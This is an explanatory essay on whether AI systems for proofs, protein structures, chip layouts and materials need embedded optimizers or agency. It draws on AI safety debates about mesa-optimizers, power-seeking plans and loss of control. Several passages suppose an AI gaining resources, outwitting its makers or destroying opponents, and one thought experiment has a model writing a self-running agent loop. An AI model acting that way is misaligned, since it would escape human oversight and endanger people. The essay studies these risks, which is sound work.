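# AI for protein structures, proofs, chip layouts and materials: when strong solutions need no embedded optimizer

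## What is an optimizer, and where can one sit when an AI produces an artifact?

AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, prove theorems, lay out computer chips and propose new crystalline materials. The output in each case is a fixed object, which we call an *artifact*: a list of atomic coordinates, a proof, a chip floor plan or a crystal structure. The *producer* is the whole running system that makes the artifact, such as a language model together with the program that feeds it error messages. The *checker* is the procedure that decides whether the artifact is good. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, and its checker is a small program called the kernel, which either accepts a proof or reports an error.

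People sometimes describe these systems as "non-agentic", or cite them as evidence that a machine can solve hard problems without pursuing a goal. Such claims can be about the artifact or the system that produced it, and may be true of one but false of the other. For example, a finished proof does nothing, but the system that wrote it may have spent four days trying approaches, reading error messages and starting again.

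### Optimizers and the things they make

Most of this debate uses the definition of an optimizer from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess program, for example, runs through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score.

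The counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well but runs no search. It is a product of optimization because a person searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. On this view, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and the quality of its results is only weak evidence about that algorithm.

A neural network comes out of one optimizer and may contain another. The learning algorithm that trains the network searches over its parameters, often billions of numbers, for values that reduce its error. Like the cap, the trained network may not search for anything. An image classifier, for example, generally just applies what it learned in training. But a network could also learn to run its own search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm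 the base optimizer and a network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*. It is hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers only partly understand what happens inside networks and, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

Abram Demski objected to the 2019 definition in a reply, *Selection vs Control*, which splits optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries many candidates and gets feedback on each, and only the final choice counts. Training a network works like this, and so does the search inside a chess program. A control process gets one pass through the world and corrects its course along the way. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room cools, without comparing alternatives. The definition covers selection but leaves out control, although some controllers,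 such as plants, achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

This dispute doesn't affect proofs and crystal structures, because they run no search and have no sensors or actuators. Demski places the bottle cap at the inanimate end of the scale because it, too, lacks sensors and actuators. The dispute matters more for producers, because a producer can steer by feedback even if nobody programmed a search into it.

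### What makes a system an agent

An *agent* observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A program that sets out to book a flight, finds that the fare has gone, and looks for another one is an agent in this sense. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree and rest it on three properties:

- Affordances are the actions open to the system. A model that can run code and send email has more of them than a model that can only print a number.
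- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess-playing AI has one, since it plays to win. A classifier that training rewards only for accurate probabilities does not, though it acquires one if its designers give errors on one class double weight for no reason in the data.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.

Agents and optimizers are overlapping but distinct categories. Software that compares a million bottle shapes and prints the cheapest is an optimizer but not an agent, because it acts on nothing outside its own memory. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues mention a chess-playing network that proposes a move instantly from learned habit. It can work towards a win throughout a game without explicitly searching over moves.

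Someone can also create an agent by combining parts that are not agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no goals. But if someone puts a goal into its input, carries out the action it suggests, feeds back the result, and repeats, the loop as a whole behaves as an agent, even though the network hasn't changed. Whether the model is an agent and whether the producer is an agent are therefore different questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about the other.

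The answers matter for arguments about AI risk because Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three properties to threaten human control, and that removing any one of them would therefore prevent most loss-of-control scenarios. If systems without agency can solve hard scientific problems, society could have the solutions without that danger. If only agents can solve them, a harmless artifact is not evidence that the process that produced it was safe.

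### Training, producer, artifact

There are three places to look for an optimizer when an AI delivers an artifact.

Training is easy to classify because it is optimization by design. Nearly all modern systems of this kind depend on trained networks, but training usually ends before the producer starts on the problem at hand.

Systems differ most in how the running producer works. Its programmers may have written a search into it, as in strong chess and Go programs, which combine learned judgement with a hand-coded search over continuations. Its network may have learned to search internally, in which case it is a mesa-optimizer. The producer may also do neither. A producer works by *direct prediction* if it computes its answer through a learned mapping from input to output, with no programmed search over alternatives, though its network may still search internally.

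The last place an optimizer can sit is in the artifact itself. An *embedded optimizer* is part of the solution, so using the solution means running the optimizer. For example, a strong chess program built as an opponent searches afresh at every move, because its makers could not list all the games in advance. The solution to a mate-in-two puzzle contains no optimizer, since it is just a few lines of notation that are complete when delivered.

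### One proof in all three places

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem prover of the same name, which settled eight problems that a public collection of formal conjectures had listed as open. One problem concerns colouring each whole number from 1 to *n* red or blue. For any *k*, once *n* is large enough, every colouring contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. W(*k*) is the smallest *n* for which this is true; for example, W(3) is 9. The prover showed that W(*k*)/2^*k* grows without limit as *k* increases.

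Training, a large optimization process, produced the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model inside h1 for this result. That process was an optimizer but, in the ordinary case, not an agent. Hubinger and colleagues likewise picture the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm with no intentions about what it creates.

The producer, by contrast, works through repeated attempts and checks. h1 gives the model a working file containing the formal statement. The model writes reasoning, edits the file, searches Mathlib (the shared library of mathematics in Lean) and tests fragments. Lean compiles every edit and returns the errors and a list of what remains to be proved. When the model submits the file or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate validator compares the result with the original statement and rejects it if it has gaps or extra assumptions. After a rejection,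 a language model condenses the record into a summary of the progress so far, the lessons of failed attempts and the names of useful lemmas, and work resumes from the current file. The loop stops when the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. Successful attempts went through as many as 1,123 of these rounds and took as long as 95 hours.

This is an agent by Bengio and colleagues' criteria, because it has actions to choose from, a goal that the loop maintains, and a capable model. Whether it is also an optimizer depends on how one reads the definition. h1 imposes no search structure, and none of its code ranks proof strategies. But it constructs a candidate, has the validator check it, and tries again until something passes, and only the last file counts. That is very close to Demski's description of selection, with the validator as a pass-or-fail objective. It seems fair to call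 the whole producer an optimizer, while leaving open whether the network searches internally between edits.

In other provers, the search is written explicitly in code. The strongest agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) runs an evolutionary search. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), it keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. Language-model subagents modify the sketches and can hand single gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised Google DeepMind system that searches the tree of possible proof steps. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, adds Monte Carlo tree search to a trained model. This method samples continuations and spends more effort on the branches that look promising.

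The user receives a Lean file. A very small one reads `example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`, with the statement to the left of `:=` and the proof to the right. The proof of the colouring theorem is far longer, but it is also text that a kernel can check. Neither proof has a goal, sensors or alternatives to weigh.

The word `decide` in that line is a tactic, a small program that Lean runs to construct the detailed proof, and some tactics do search. One of them, `aesop`, tries combinations of rules until one proves the goal. Compiling a Lean source file can therefore mean running a narrow, short-lived search, which ends before the kernel starts checking the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust tactics, however complicated they are, because each must output a fully explicit proof for the kernel to check. This explicit proof, called the *proof term*, contains no optimizer,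 so the claim that a proof is static strictly applies to the term rather than the source file.

For this theorem, "non-agentic" is true of the training algorithm and the artifact but false of the producer. A model that wrote the same file in one pass, without compiler feedback, would be a far less agentic producer. A human could also have written it. The kernel's check would give the same result in each case, so we can't tell from the file or the result what kind of system produced the proof.

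### The four domains

Proofs are the clearest case because checking one takes little compute and the result is close to final for the formal statement. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the Lean kernel checked all of Mathlib and its dependencies in 44.5 minutes on one thread of a laptop processor. A second checker, which Carneiro wrote independently in Lean itself, took 58.8 minutes. Both runs replay stored proof terms, so neither time includes running tactics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof, so human readers must judge the statement's meaning.

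Proteins are at the other extreme, because to check a predicted structure against nature, a laboratory has to make the protein, purify it, often crystallise it, and measure it. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) gives a cost of about $70,000 per structure for high-throughput methods, though that figure is from 2009 and may well be out of date. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* (2022) reports that by late 2022 the main public archive offered nearly 200,000 experimental structures and one million computed models. Most of those models therefore cannot have been checked by their own experiment.

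Chip designers and materials scientists use two kinds of checks. They sort through many candidates with a *proxy score*, a quick-to-compute measure that stands in for the quality they want, and reserve the slower test for a few. The times in the table for these two domains are rough orders of magnitude.

| Domain | What goes in | What comes out | What checks it | Time and cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
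| Protein structure | The protein's sequence of amino acids | A position in space for each atom | Comparison with a laboratory measurement, such as X-ray crystallography | Often months; about $70,000 per structure in the 2009 estimate |
| Formal proof | A statement in a formal language | A file that proves it | The proof assistant's kernel | Usually seconds to minutes; almost free |
| Chip layout | A list of components and their connections, plus the chip's outline | A place on the chip for each component | A proxy score such as total wire length, then full routing and timing analysis | Seconds to minutes for the proxy; hours to days of specialised software for the full analysis |
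| Material | A choice of chemical elements or a desired property | A crystal structure, the repeating arrangement of atoms | A computed energy, then synthesis and measurement | Minutes to days of computing for the energy; days to months in a laboratory |

The last column describes only checking, and finding the artifact can cost far more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allowed AI systems $300 for each of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. With a success rate of 3%, it puts the expected cost of one solution at roughly $10,000, while the kernel's check of the result costs almost nothing. This gap makes a loop like h1's practical. The producer can submit each edit to Lean and learn within moments what went wrong, whereas no protein laboratory could run a new crystallography experiment every time a model moved an atom.

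## Why would the solution to an open-ended problem contain an optimizer when a proof or a structure does not?

A proof, a set of atomic coordinates and a chip floor plan are *one-shot deliverables*, meaning that they are complete when the user receives them and need not react to anything that happens afterwards. A problem is *open-ended* if its solution must respond to events that could not have been listed in advance. Building a company is an open-ended problem because its founders cannot list everything that competitors, customers and courts will do. Several AI safety researchers have argued that a solution to an open-ended problem will usually contain an optimizer.

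*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) goes point by point through AI researcher Rohin Shah's summary of a debate from late 2021. The debate was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. According to Shah, Yudkowsky held that a plan with a very large effect on the world has to come from "consequentialist" reasoning, which means predicting what might happen, noticing obstacles and searching for ways around them. Ngo thought that people might get such plans more safely from an AI that only states them and never carries them out.

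Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain Yudkowsky's point by reconstructing a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Raemon uses "consequentialist" for anything that thinks, predicts and plans to bring about particular results, not in the ethical sense. Nate Soares of MIRI, who joined the discussion, uses the clearer word *reasoner*. A reasoner that compares options by their predicted results is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

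### Counting the plans that work

Wentworth, in Raemon's paraphrase, imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the workable ones to involve reasoners that acquire resources. Reasoning from goals to actions is fairly simple to describe and useful for almost any goal, so it appears in plans of every kind. Human values take a lot of information to specify, so most ways of acquiring resources conflict with them.

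Wentworth is describing the list of workable plans, before anyone has chosen or carried one out. He thinks the problem lies in the search for a plan that works, and that people mistakenly locate it in an AI that decides and acts. An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, has to draw its answers from the same list, and making it honest wouldn't change what most of the workable plans look like.

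Raemon doubts that people screening the plans could always recognise a bad one, and expects that they would have to read a great many to find a good one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, was less worried about how rare good plans are. He argued that if people can tell good plans from bad, they can train a system to find the good ones. If one plan in ten billion is good, rather than one in a hundred, finding it takes about 33 bits of information instead of 7, which he didn't consider a fundamental obstacle. Oliver Habryka replied that if judging one plan takes ten hours of thought, judging a hundred million takes about 100,000 years. Steinhardt answered that judges can also rank the failed plans against each other, so the system can start learning long before its first success.

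They did not settle the question, but the effort needed to judge each attempt clearly makes a big difference. A theorem prover can fail far more often than Habryka's judge could tolerate, because checking a proof takes little effort.

The word "most" raises a more basic difficulty. The commenter Dweomite pointed out that for every plan that amounts to "build a reasoner and give it the problem", there is another that contains no reasoner and consists of exactly the steps the reasoner would have taken, though it may be far longer. Dweomite therefore preferred to say that most *simple* workable plans involve reasoners, and suggested that the hard problems may be just those where leaving out the reasoner makes a plan much longer. Another commenter, tailcalled, thought the correction changed little, because talking about "most" plans in an infinite space requires weighting them, and any such weighting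 will favour the simple ones.

Whether a solution contains an optimizer also depends on the form the answer can take. tailcalled considered an oracle that can only return a chemical mixture to inject into patients. A power-seeking answer would have to be something like a mixture of nanobots that take over the world and do cancer research, which is far more complicated than a drug. If the oracle instead returns a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some power before it can affect a patient, and it is a short step from there to gaining more. In an example closer to chips and materials, Donald Hobson described using enough computing power to simulate every small arrangement of atoms and pick the smallest that works as an OR gate, a basic component of digital circuits. A large arrangement might contain a computer running an AI, but Hobson thought a search over arrangements of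 100 atoms should be fine. The crystal structures that materials scientists search for are usually specified by a small repeating unit, which is also too small to contain a reasoner.

Nobody in the discussion proved Wentworth's claim. It is an intuition about how many plans of each kind exist, and nobody defined a way to count them.

### A plan too large to write down

In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Soares gave a more concrete reason to expect a reasoner inside the plan. The world is large and chaotic, so a full plan has to specify what to do in every situation that might come up, which makes it too big to write. His example is a scientist doing biology experiments. Replacing the scientist with written instructions would require a tree that branches at every result and specifies the next experiment on each branch.

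We can put numbers on this. Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible outcomes, and the best next experiment depends on everything seen so far. A complete plan names one first experiment, 10 second experiments (one for each outcome of the first), 100 third experiments, and so on up to 10^19 versions of the twentieth. That makes

1 + 10 + 10^2 + … + 10^19 = (10^20 − 1)/9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19

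decision points. A computer that wrote out a billion of them every second would need about 350 years. A plan that ignores the outcomes is a list of 20 experiments.

Soares adds that even with unlimited paper, there would not be enough time to write the tree. A scientist often responds to a surprising result by digesting it and reorganising how they think about the subject. Whoever writes the tree in advance has to do that work for every result that might occur, including those that never will. A reasoner compresses the tree, because the plan need only include an instruction for it to do some science and digest the actual results. The reasoner then has to think about only the 20 decision points that the project reaches.

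But the figure of 1.1 × 10^19 is a worst case. If the best next experiment depends only on the latest outcome and the position in the sequence, a table of the right choices needs only 191 entries: one for the first experiment and 10 for each of the other 19. Following the table involves no search, only responding to events as Demski's thermostat does. So a large number of possible histories doesn't by itself make a reasoner necessary. The right response must also depend on the history in a way that no short table or rule captures. When commenters pressed him, Soares accepted a similar point, that there are degrees of compression short of a full reasoner.

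Soares had said that no oracle could tell you at the start of a chess game which moves to play, because the tree of possible games is too big. Richard Korzekwa wondered whether a short set of written instructions might still let a weak player beat one particular expert once. Perhaps an oracle could find a sequence of moves to which the expert's replies are nearly forced. Martin Randall estimated that if each reply is 98% predictable, a line of 40 moves works only about 45% of the time, and real replies are much less predictable. He also followed the likely replies in one well-known opening, using world champion Magnus Carlsen's games for the first few, and found that the chance of the game still following the line fell to about 20% after six moves. Rafael Harth, who had defended the idea, abandoned it. Chess has a small board, fixed rules and no hidden information, so a plan for a company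 or a war should go out of date far sooner than a plan for a chess game.

If the task is too chaotic for a written plan, Soares concludes, an oracle can give only four kinds of output:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It reports that it ran out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time.
- It asks for observations as they come in, and answers each with only the next action, which people will by default be unable to understand.

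Soares considers an oracle that gives either kind of failure report about as useful as a rock. If the plan includes a reasoner, the artifact contains an embedded optimizer, and people have to make sure its goals are acceptable. If the oracle has to keep receiving observations, it becomes part of the running solution and never delivers a finished artifact, so calling it an "oracle" is falsely reassuring.

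A proof needs no optimizer because there is a fifth possibility, a fixed answer short enough to write down. Soares thought it plausible that even a cure for cancer could be found without a reasoner, through a huge amount of fast trial and error that followed a plan fixed in advance. But he said he knew of no *pivotal act* that looked as easy. In this debate, a pivotal act is a step large enough to remove the danger from AI for the whole world.

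His reservation points to an ambiguity in the example. "Curing cancer" can mean the research programme, which has to respond to thousands of surprising results, or the drug it produces, which is a molecule with a formula and, like a bottle cap, needs no optimizer inside it.

### What it is worth to respond to later events

Decision theory has a standard measure of how much one gains by waiting for an observation before acting:

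E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *o*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *o*)]

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an observation that arrives only after the handover, and *u*(*a*, *o*) measures how good the result is if we take action *a* and observe *o*. E is the probability-weighted average over possible observations, and "max over *a*" is the highest value any action achieves. The first term allows a different best action for each *o*, because we choose after observing it, while the second requires one action for all of them. The difference is the value a perfect reasoner adds at the time of use, and a real one adds less because it makes mistakes.

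If drug A cures an infection in 60% of patients and drug B cures it in the other 40%, a doctor who must choose before seeing any test results does best by giving everyone drug A. With a cure scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.6. A doctor who first sees a test that identifies the right drug cures everyone, so observing the result raises the average by 0.4, to 1.

The difference can't be negative, because someone who sees the observation is free to ignore it. It is zero exactly when a single action is best whatever the observation is. A formal proof meets this condition. Let *a* be the file the producer hands over, and let *u* be 1 if the file proves the theorem and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing that happens later can make a valid proof invalid, so *u* depends only on *a*, the two terms are equal, and including an optimizer with the proof would add nothing.

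For a protein with one stable shape, one set of coordinates is correct regardless of later events. But the predicted coordinates may be wrong, and a later measurement would then lead people to prefer different ones. Because of this uncertainty, the expected benefit of being able to revise the coordinates is above zero. Better prediction reduces that benefit, and any replacement file would also be fixed.

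With perfect prediction, the solution to an open-ended problem wouldn't need an optimizer either. Harth remarked that someone who could foresee all of Carlsen's replies could beat him with half a page of moves. A protein's shape exists before anyone measures it, and a predictor can work towards it from the sequence, but nobody can work out a rival firm's next five decisions that way.

A positive difference doesn't prove that the solution needs an optimizer. The doctor's 0.4 comes from a two-line rule: if the test shows A, give drug A, and otherwise give drug B. The formula measures how much responding helps, whether the response comes from a table, a rule or a reasoner. A solution needs an embedded optimizer only if later observations change the best action by enough to matter and the full set of responses is too complicated for a table or rule that somebody could write in advance.

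This does not show how the producer found its answer. In the formula, *o* arrives after the handover. A theorem prover such as h1 gets its observations earlier, as error messages from Lean, and the best next edit usually depends on the message. If we apply the same formula to a single edit, with the message as *o*, the difference will often be well above zero. A reasoner may therefore be very useful for finding a proof, even though the finished proof does not need one.

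In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) apply the compression argument to the system that does the work. They argue that large scientific projects run into many varied, unforeseen obstacles. Working out a response to every possible obstacle in advance would take a huge amount of computation, and the stored responses would fail as soon as a new class of obstacle appeared. It takes less computation, and is more reliable, to represent the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle appears. They conclude that an AI able to do such projects will behave, at least approximately, as if it were choosing actions to reach an outcome.

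Barnett and Gillen's examples of work on this scale include the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is a text and contains no optimizer, but if Barnett and Gillen are right, the system that produces such a text will be goal-directed. Direct prediction of a proof that hard, in a single pass, would be evidence against their view.

### Ngo's list of tasks

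Ngo objected that the argument seems to prove too much. He invited readers to go through Raemon's post and replace "cure cancer" with each of these tasks in turn:

1. beat a grandmaster at chess
2. write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
3. solve the Riemann hypothesis
4. build a billion-dollar company
5. cure cancer
6. build a ten-trillion-dollar company
7. take control of the United States
8. solve the alignment problem, that is, get powerful AI to do what people intend
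9. take over the galaxy

The reasoning has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to suppose that it holds for the galaxy. Claiming that it also holds for curing cancer requires a reason beyond the fact that humans need a lot of agency to do it. Ngo noted that humans are poorly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us so easily at chess, and that less agentic systems might beat us at cancer research too.

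Ngo was asking when training an AI for a task will yield a dangerous agent. Ordering the list by whether the solution contains an optimizer would give a different result. Ngo places both chess and the Riemann hypothesis near the harmless end, but only the chess-playing program contains an embedded optimizer; a proof of the hypothesis doesn't. Such an optimizer can be quite harmless if it can only choose chess moves.

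Commenters proposed several places to draw Ngo's line. DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Garrett Baker suggested that it depends on whether designers can fully specify the goal or verify the effects of a plan. Ngo asked DaemonicSigil why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought some tasks must be above it. In DaemonicSigil's example, a special-purpose algorithm might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but an AI would have to outwit people to make the money by selling a real product against established competitors. It would then be close to noticing that it could also outwit its makers.

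Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought that even chess is safe only because programmers can describe the whole space of moves and give the program no means of doing anything else. A person told to win at chess by any means would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. If they had to beat something stronger, they would acquire resources. Mowshowitz expected a general and powerful AI to reason the same way, perhaps to the point of destroying its possible opponents. He proposed asking, for any task, whether it is easier to solve it directly with the means at hand or to gain power first. He thought gaining power first is easier for most things worth doing.

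Ngo agreed with nearly all of this but said it missed his question. In his view, a highly agentic and highly intelligent AI will do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behaviour reveals little about the task. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. Humans dominated the planet without solving the Riemann hypothesis, he argued, because evolution had shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. An AI might instead be very good at science and comparatively bad at taking over the world. Ngo expected this reasoning to stop working once systems became so capable that they could take over easily despite being comparatively bad at it.

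This seems to me the better framing of the dispute because it asks about the systems people build instead of all possible minds, and evidence can help answer that question. An AI's success at a task on the list supports Ngo's view only to the extent that the AI is not very agentic.

### Danger without an agent

Some people think agency is the wrong thing to look for. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues this with a story about a language model that has no goals, no memory between runs and no ability to act. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

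The program is a crude agent with a stated goal. The model wrote it without having the goal of creating an agent. Training had made the model good at finding effective answers, and putting a capable model in a loop is one. In the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. Once running, the program might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. It might also start many copies of the model that begin to coordinate, keep records and improve the program that runs them. On this view, very good answers to broad questions are dangerous because they make powerful things accessible, and agents are only the most accessible of these.

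The story reverses the case of h1, where an agent produces an inert proof. Here, a model that isn't an agent produces an artifact that contains an optimizer, so a passive producer doesn't guarantee passive outputs. The story is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a case is conceivable but not how often it would happen. It also depends on the user accepting any kind of text as an answer. A prover that must return a proof of a fixed statement can't answer with a program for acquiring paperclips, at least if its checker is sound.

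This idea can be summarized as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", which one commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* called clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The essay's author replied that improving the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying it out or wanting someone to, and that agency is mostly about the latter two. *Agents are dangerous* puts more weight on agency. It argues that optimization is potentially dangerous but agents are more likely to be, because a general-purpose search can extend to anything in the agent's model of the world and because agents can give themselves more power to optimize.

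Another commenter offered the length of a piece of wood, measured to the nearest atom, as an example of a highly optimized output that is plainly harmless. The measuring equipment might be dangerous, but the result is a number on paper. The author agreed and explained that the domain is narrow, so a number has little room for anything dangerous, however hard someone works to get it right. The same explanation covers a proof term or a list of coordinates, and it reduces much of the disagreement to how broad a range of answers the question allows.

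In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about Ngo's proposal for an AI that only states plans. He says that leaving the execution to humans is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world, and that if they are too weak to have large effects, the AI is strategically equivalent to a rock. He would rather people dropped the word "agent" here. He also suspects that optimists switch between examples, picturing the AI giving out recipes for nanotechnology when asked whether it is powerful, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked whether it is safe.

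Shah agrees that the reasoning behind high-impact plans is the frightening part, but thinks separating planning from acting helps more. On this view, a stated plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it leads. Shah thinks there is a fair chance that this prevents disaster until AI can help end the danger. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a nanomachine design with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. A Lean proof can also be too long for anyone to read, but the kernel checks every step against fixed rules, and no comparable checker exists for a plan's effects on the world.

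## How are protein structures predicted without an agent?

There is no fast, decisive way to check a predicted protein structure either, but AI systems predict structures very well, and the most successful systems are not agents. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that determining one structure in the laboratory takes months to years. At that time, scientists had solved the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins and knew the sequences of billions. The paper's system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts the structure of a 384-amino-acid chain in about a minute on one graphics processor.

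The first AlphaFold, from 2018, ran an explicit search. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that the neural network predicted the distances between amino acids and the angles along the chain. A separate program combined these predictions into a function that was lowest for shapes that agreed with them, then adjusted the shape step by step to reduce the function's value. That program was an optimizer inside the producer. AlphaFold 2's network outputs coordinates directly, without this program.

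### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts with the protein's sequence, written as one letter per amino acid. Standard programs search databases for related proteins from other organisms and line up their sequences in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. The programs also fetch a few solved structures of related proteins (*templates*), if any exist.

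The alignment contains clues about the shape because evolution tends to remove mutations that stop a protein from folding. Suppose positions 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein. A bulkier amino acid at position 12 may then disrupt the fold unless a smaller one appears at position 47. Across many species, these two columns of the alignment tend to change together, which suggests that the positions are close in space even though they are far apart along the chain.

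The network keeps two arrays of numbers. One represents the alignment. The other is the *pair representation*, which has an entry for every pair of positions (90,000 entries for a chain of 300) and accumulates evidence about how the two are placed relative to each other. A stack of 48 blocks, the Evoformer, updates both arrays and passes information between them. Some of the updates work on triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart, so the network revises its entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

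The *structure module* then turns the pair representation into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All of them start at the same point, and the module repeatedly shifts and rotates each one. Neighbouring amino acids can temporarily separate during this process, so the module can improve every part of the protein at once without having to keep the chain connected.

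The system feeds the result back into the network and runs it again, a step that Jumper and colleagues call *recycling*. To track the intermediate steps, they trained extra structure modules to predict a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes, which gave 192 structures per protein. Accuracy mostly rose smoothly. For one protein, the network reached the final structure within a few layers, but for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces for many layers before settling on a structure. The network may have learned something like a search, although nobody programmed one into these layers. Other researchers report evidence that it learned an energy function.

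Finally, a small network estimates how accurate each part of the structure is. The system runs five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 and keeps the structure with the highest estimated accuracy. It can also adjust that structure by gradient descent on a *force field*, a formula that approximates the physical energy of an arrangement of atoms. This last step is an explicit optimizer. It removes impossible bond geometry, but Jumper and colleagues found that it does not make the structure more accurate.

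AlphaFold 2 therefore uses a little optimization in peripheral steps, but most of its accuracy comes from a learned mapping. It is also far from being an agent by Bengio and colleagues' criteria, because it can only output numbers. Recycling somewhat resembles the loop in the theorem prover h1, but h1 gets new information from Lean's error messages, whereas recycling returns only the network's own last prediction and adds no information about the actual protein during the run.

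### How the field keeps score

Since 1994, research groups have tested their prediction methods every two years in a blind test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, release only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the experimental structures. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

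CASP's standard score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". It uses one carbon atom from each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the largest percentage of these atoms that can lie within 1 Å of their true positions when we lay the predicted structure over the real one as a rigid object. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the corresponding percentages for 2, 4 and 8 Å.

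Suppose a protein has ten amino acids, and one way of laying the structures over each other is best for all four distances. The errors are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.1, 5.0, 7.2 and 12 Å. Three atoms are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, seven within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90)/4 = 60. Moving the last atom to 50 Å away would not lower the score further, so one badly placed tail cannot ruin the score of a good prediction. As a rule of thumb, a random guess scores about 20, and a prediction that scores above 90 is about as good as a structure determined by experiment.

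### What the network learned from

Direct prediction works only if there is a mapping to learn and enough data to learn it from. For proteins, one source of data was the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues trained on structures released up to April 2018. The network predicted the structure of a stretch of a known protein, a loss function measured how far the predicted atoms were from their true positions, and the learning algorithm adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Training took about 10 million samples. They then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

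The other source was the evolutionary record. One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for related proteins covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues also repeated their CASP14 predictions without certain sequence databases, which included many sequences collected from soil and seawater. Removing either of two large databases lowered the average GDT score by less than 1 point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because those proteins had few relatives in the remaining databases.

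The network's specialised design seems less essential than the data. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) dropped the pair representation and the triangle updates, and used only the general-purpose transformer blocks found in language models. Their largest model is competitive with the best specialised ones on standard tests. However, they trained it on about 9 million "distilled" structures, which are other models' predictions, as well as on PDB data, so some of its accuracy may come indirectly from models that use the specialised design. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) went further and taught a chat model to predict structures from its own internal states, with accuracy comparable to SimpleFold's.

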